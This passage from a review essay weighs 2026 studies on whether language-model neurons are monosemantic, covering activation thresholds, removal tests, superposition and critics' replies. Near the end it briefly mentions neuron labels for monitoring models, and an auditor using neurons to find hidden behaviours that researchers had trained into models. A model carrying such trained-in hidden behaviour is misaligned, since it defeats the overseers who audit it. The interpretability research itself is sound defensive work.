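Cammarata also audited Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. By Cammarata's preliminary estimate, about nine in ten neuron poles do mainly one thing, sometimes with minor related functions. About 7% do two related things, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles, so at least 65,000 would be unexplained. Cammarata found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

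Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately affects the result. If a neuron's positive activations stand for tornadoes and its negative ones for legal contracts, both poles are clean, but the neuron stands for two unrelated things. This is the simplest form of superposition in the toy model, where pairs of features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. To rule it out, one would need to know how often the two poles of a neuron are related, as well as how many poles are clean.

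The estimate also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and Trump's associates. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Ignoring the weak activations makes both neurons look more specific. When Cammarata considered only strong activations in some small samples, about 97% of neurons did not mix unrelated things.

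Finally, someone has to decide what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks that most neurons that still look polysemantic have grown by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends its job step by step to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but the first and last are related only through "diy". A rater who sees only the examples may therefore count two jobs where a rater who knows the steps will count one.

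Cammarata acknowledges all this and advises against relying on a single score, arguing that the reason things share a neuron matters more. That is reasonable for someone trying to understand how networks learn, but a researcher who wants to use neuron labels to monitor a model needs to know how often the labels will be wrong.

### Strong activations and weak ones

In November, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer's MLP consists of many smaller MLPs called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

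They first set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, this rise would lower the probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token from 13.5% to 12.8%.

Tigges and colleagues choose their threshold by its effect on the network's predictions, which partly justifies it. Bowers needed to justify a threshold for grandmother cells too.

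Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the neuron's activations into "modes" with different roles. Most neurons have only one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. For example, one neuron is mainly for Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

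They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection:** A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** The researchers removed a neuron's activations and replaced them with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, for strong activations.
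- **Synthesis:** The agents wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection result is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is usually easy to rule out. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 100, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. When the judge predicts that the neuron will fire, it is right only about 16% of the time. Synthesis is a harder test, because the agents had to understand the neuron well enough to outdo a huge collection of real text. But synthesis can succeed for a neuron's main mode without revealing a second one.

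The removal test covered only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the four families of "dense" models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The number of neurons needed still rose in every family, because the total grew faster than the share fell.

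| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are consistent with the circuits of 200 neurons. A few hundred neurons may account for the choice between "is" and "are", while predicting the next word from the whole vocabulary takes more than a hundred thousand. But explaining a model's predictions by interpreting every neuron involved would take more work as models grew.

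If a model needs 21.5% of its neurons for the average token, then the average neuron is needed for 21.5% of tokens. Even in Goodfire's test, the average expert neuron was kept for 7.8% of the tokens that reached it, which is far more often than the Titanic comes up. A few neurons that matter almost all the time could account for part of this average. Apart from those, many of the activations that the model needs must occur outside the narrow topics that people use to label neurons.

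inneratom-ai raise two further problems. Goodfire left one expert alone because it is active for every token. If that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces this to 12%.

The other problem is that a router can make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert receives only a few kinds of token, its neurons can't respond to the others. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not tried this on the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the objection may not apply there.

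### John the Ripper and John the apostle

The studies so far mostly label a neuron by what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also looked at what each neuron contributes to the model's output. They did this work in a fellowship program at Anthropic, using openly available models.

They used the J-lens to translate output vectors into words. Elie explains in *J-space, open models* that the method starts by making a small change to the residual stream at one layer and recording how the final layer changes. Averaging these effects over many prompts gives the layer's typical influence on the output, which can then be used to calculate which tokens a given vector makes more likely.

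One neuron in layer 28 of Llama is active for text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by what activates it, but in both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This supports the claim that neurons are readable, but it covers only simultaneous contributions. A neuron could still contribute one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. The "John" neuron doesn't do this, because its gate opens only for negative activations. The J-lens averages over prompts and gives its results as tokens, so it may also miss contributions that matter only in unusual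 contexts or that no token expresses.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Earlier work had suggested that representations change from layer to layer, in which case a label might apply only in the layer where the researcher had found it.

Their third result is that the neurons involved when a model recalls a fact generally stand for concepts related to it, so a researcher can interpret the parts even though the fact is spread across many neurons. Single neurons had seemed the wrong place to look for facts because it usually takes changes to many of them to make a model get a fact wrong.

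### Superposition between the neurons

Even if neurons are mostly clean, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models that are near their full capacity. A network with capacity to spare wouldn't need to compress anything.

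One of her reasons is that the residual stream needs compression much more. Llama's 459,000 neurons all add their outputs to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, which is 112 neurons for each dimension. At most 4,096 output vectors can be at right angles to each other, so giving each neuron its own concept requires superposition in the residual stream, unless the neurons mostly duplicate one another.

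Another of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64. If k unrelated contributions have equal strength, they interfere with any one feature by about √k/64 of that feature's strength, which is 16% for 100 contributions, 49% for 1,000 and 156% for 10,000. So if tens of thousands of neurons matter for a token, either their contributions vary greatly in strength or many of them point in similar directions.

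A neuron can remove some of this noise with its gate, but only if it isn't adding a mixture of features. Linsefors thinks it probably isn't worthwhile for a network to correct the errors that would result. She also notes that a method Goodfire uses to break a model's weights into components found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons.

Experiments with small networks somewhat support her view. One toy model appeared to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's advantage to an accidental mixing of the inputs, which also affected the answers it was trained to give. Without this mixing, the advantage disappeared. But the result concerns one toy model and doesn't prove that neurons can never compute in superposition.

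Linsefors's view would explain why sparse autoencoders and neuron labels both seem to work. Researchers have trained many autoencoders on the residual stream, where superposition is likely, whereas the 2026 studies looked inside the MLPs.

### How much does a label explain?

Several researchers responded to Cammarata's essay in October, before Goodfire's technical study appeared. Their comments are taken from *Media Monitor*'s summary of the MIT Technology Review article, so the wording is not their own. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Cammarata does call the essay a working hypothesis. The later experiments address part of this criticism, but they don't make it easier to explain how thousands of neurons work together.

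Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic idea of the field. It isn't clear how one would measure such a percentage, but his estimate doesn't conflict with the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main function. Someone could know what a neuron represents without knowing how the model reaches its answers. For example, a label for the "John" neuron doesn't explain how the model arrived at John as the right answer.

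Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) also reports him saying that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Arora and colleagues first reported small circuits of neurons in November 2025, eleven months before the essay, so part of the finding was not new. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken the claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

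Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice. An AI agent or a simple search chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They changed a model's behavior about as well as trained steering methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that researchers had trained into models. Neurons are therefore a useful tool that needs no additional training.

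*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a blog post, points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these techniques work on those companies' private models. The post adds that interpretability was supposed to help people anticipate unexpected behavior in situations nobody had tested. A description based on ordinary text may fail in those situations. Tigges and colleagues' synthesis test goes beyond ordinary text, but it searches only for inputs that fit the description.

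### Localist units or microfeatures?

A localist could cite a neuron for the Titanic as support. It responds most strongly to one familiar thing, and the model may have several such neurons, which Page's definition allows. Many neurons contribute to one piece of knowledge, but this doesn't count against localism if those neurons are spare copies of each other.

Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons that help represent a fact generally stand for different concepts related to it, rather than being localist copies that each stand for the whole fact. For the authorship of the fourth Gospel, some neurons might stand for the Bible, some for authors and one for the name "John". Hinton and colleagues described this arrangement in 1986, in which meaningful units each help represent many items. It also lets a model represent more facts than it has neurons without using any neuron for unrelated purposes.

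By "microfeature", Hinton and colleagues meant a property finer than an everyday concept. The name fits a neuron for the letters "iy", but not one for Trump or the Titanic. Barlow's "cardinal" cells, which stand for meaningful things and work in combination, may be a closer match in this respect. But Barlow expected only a few such cells to be active at a time, and a large language model needs many thousands of neurons for each token.

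The results are harder to reconcile with Smolensky's view that single neurons have no conceptual meaning. They also bear on Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument that some networks have no beliefs, which applied only to networks whose knowledge is widely distributed and whose hidden units have no clear meaning. Language models seem to have widely distributed knowledge but hidden units with clear meanings, so the argument doesn't apply to them as it stands.

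We can apply the four tests from the debate over grandmother cells to the separate question of whether any one neuron represents an item X.

| Test | Evidence from the 2026 studies |
|---|---|
| Active only for X | Often true of strong activations, less so of weak ones |
| Active for every X | Little direct evidence |
| Needed for X | Usually not, where X is a fact |
| Later stages treat it as X | Good evidence for some neurons |

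The evidence on the last test is much better for language models than for brain cells, because researchers can change a neuron's output and observe the effect. In the most extensive attempt, the *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and down and asked the model, "Who are you?" In about 4% of the 884,736 replies, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. Pushing one neuron made it say it was a smallpox virus. But each push was 0.5 to 1.25 times the size of the whole residual stream. Pushes this large show what a neuron's output vector can do, but the neuron may do something different in normal use. Arora and colleagues' experiment on cities and capitals is better evidence, because changing the neurons for an intermediate step changed the answer that depended on it.

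The evidence is weakest on the second test. Researchers usually start from the text that activates a neuron and look for what it has in common, so they miss cases where the concept is present but the neuron doesn't activate. Comparing with random text also reveals few of these cases, because random passages rarely mention the Titanic. A better test would start with a large collection of passages about the Titanic, chosen without looking at the neuron, and count how many activate it. Sparse autoencoders failed a test of this kind when the latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short".
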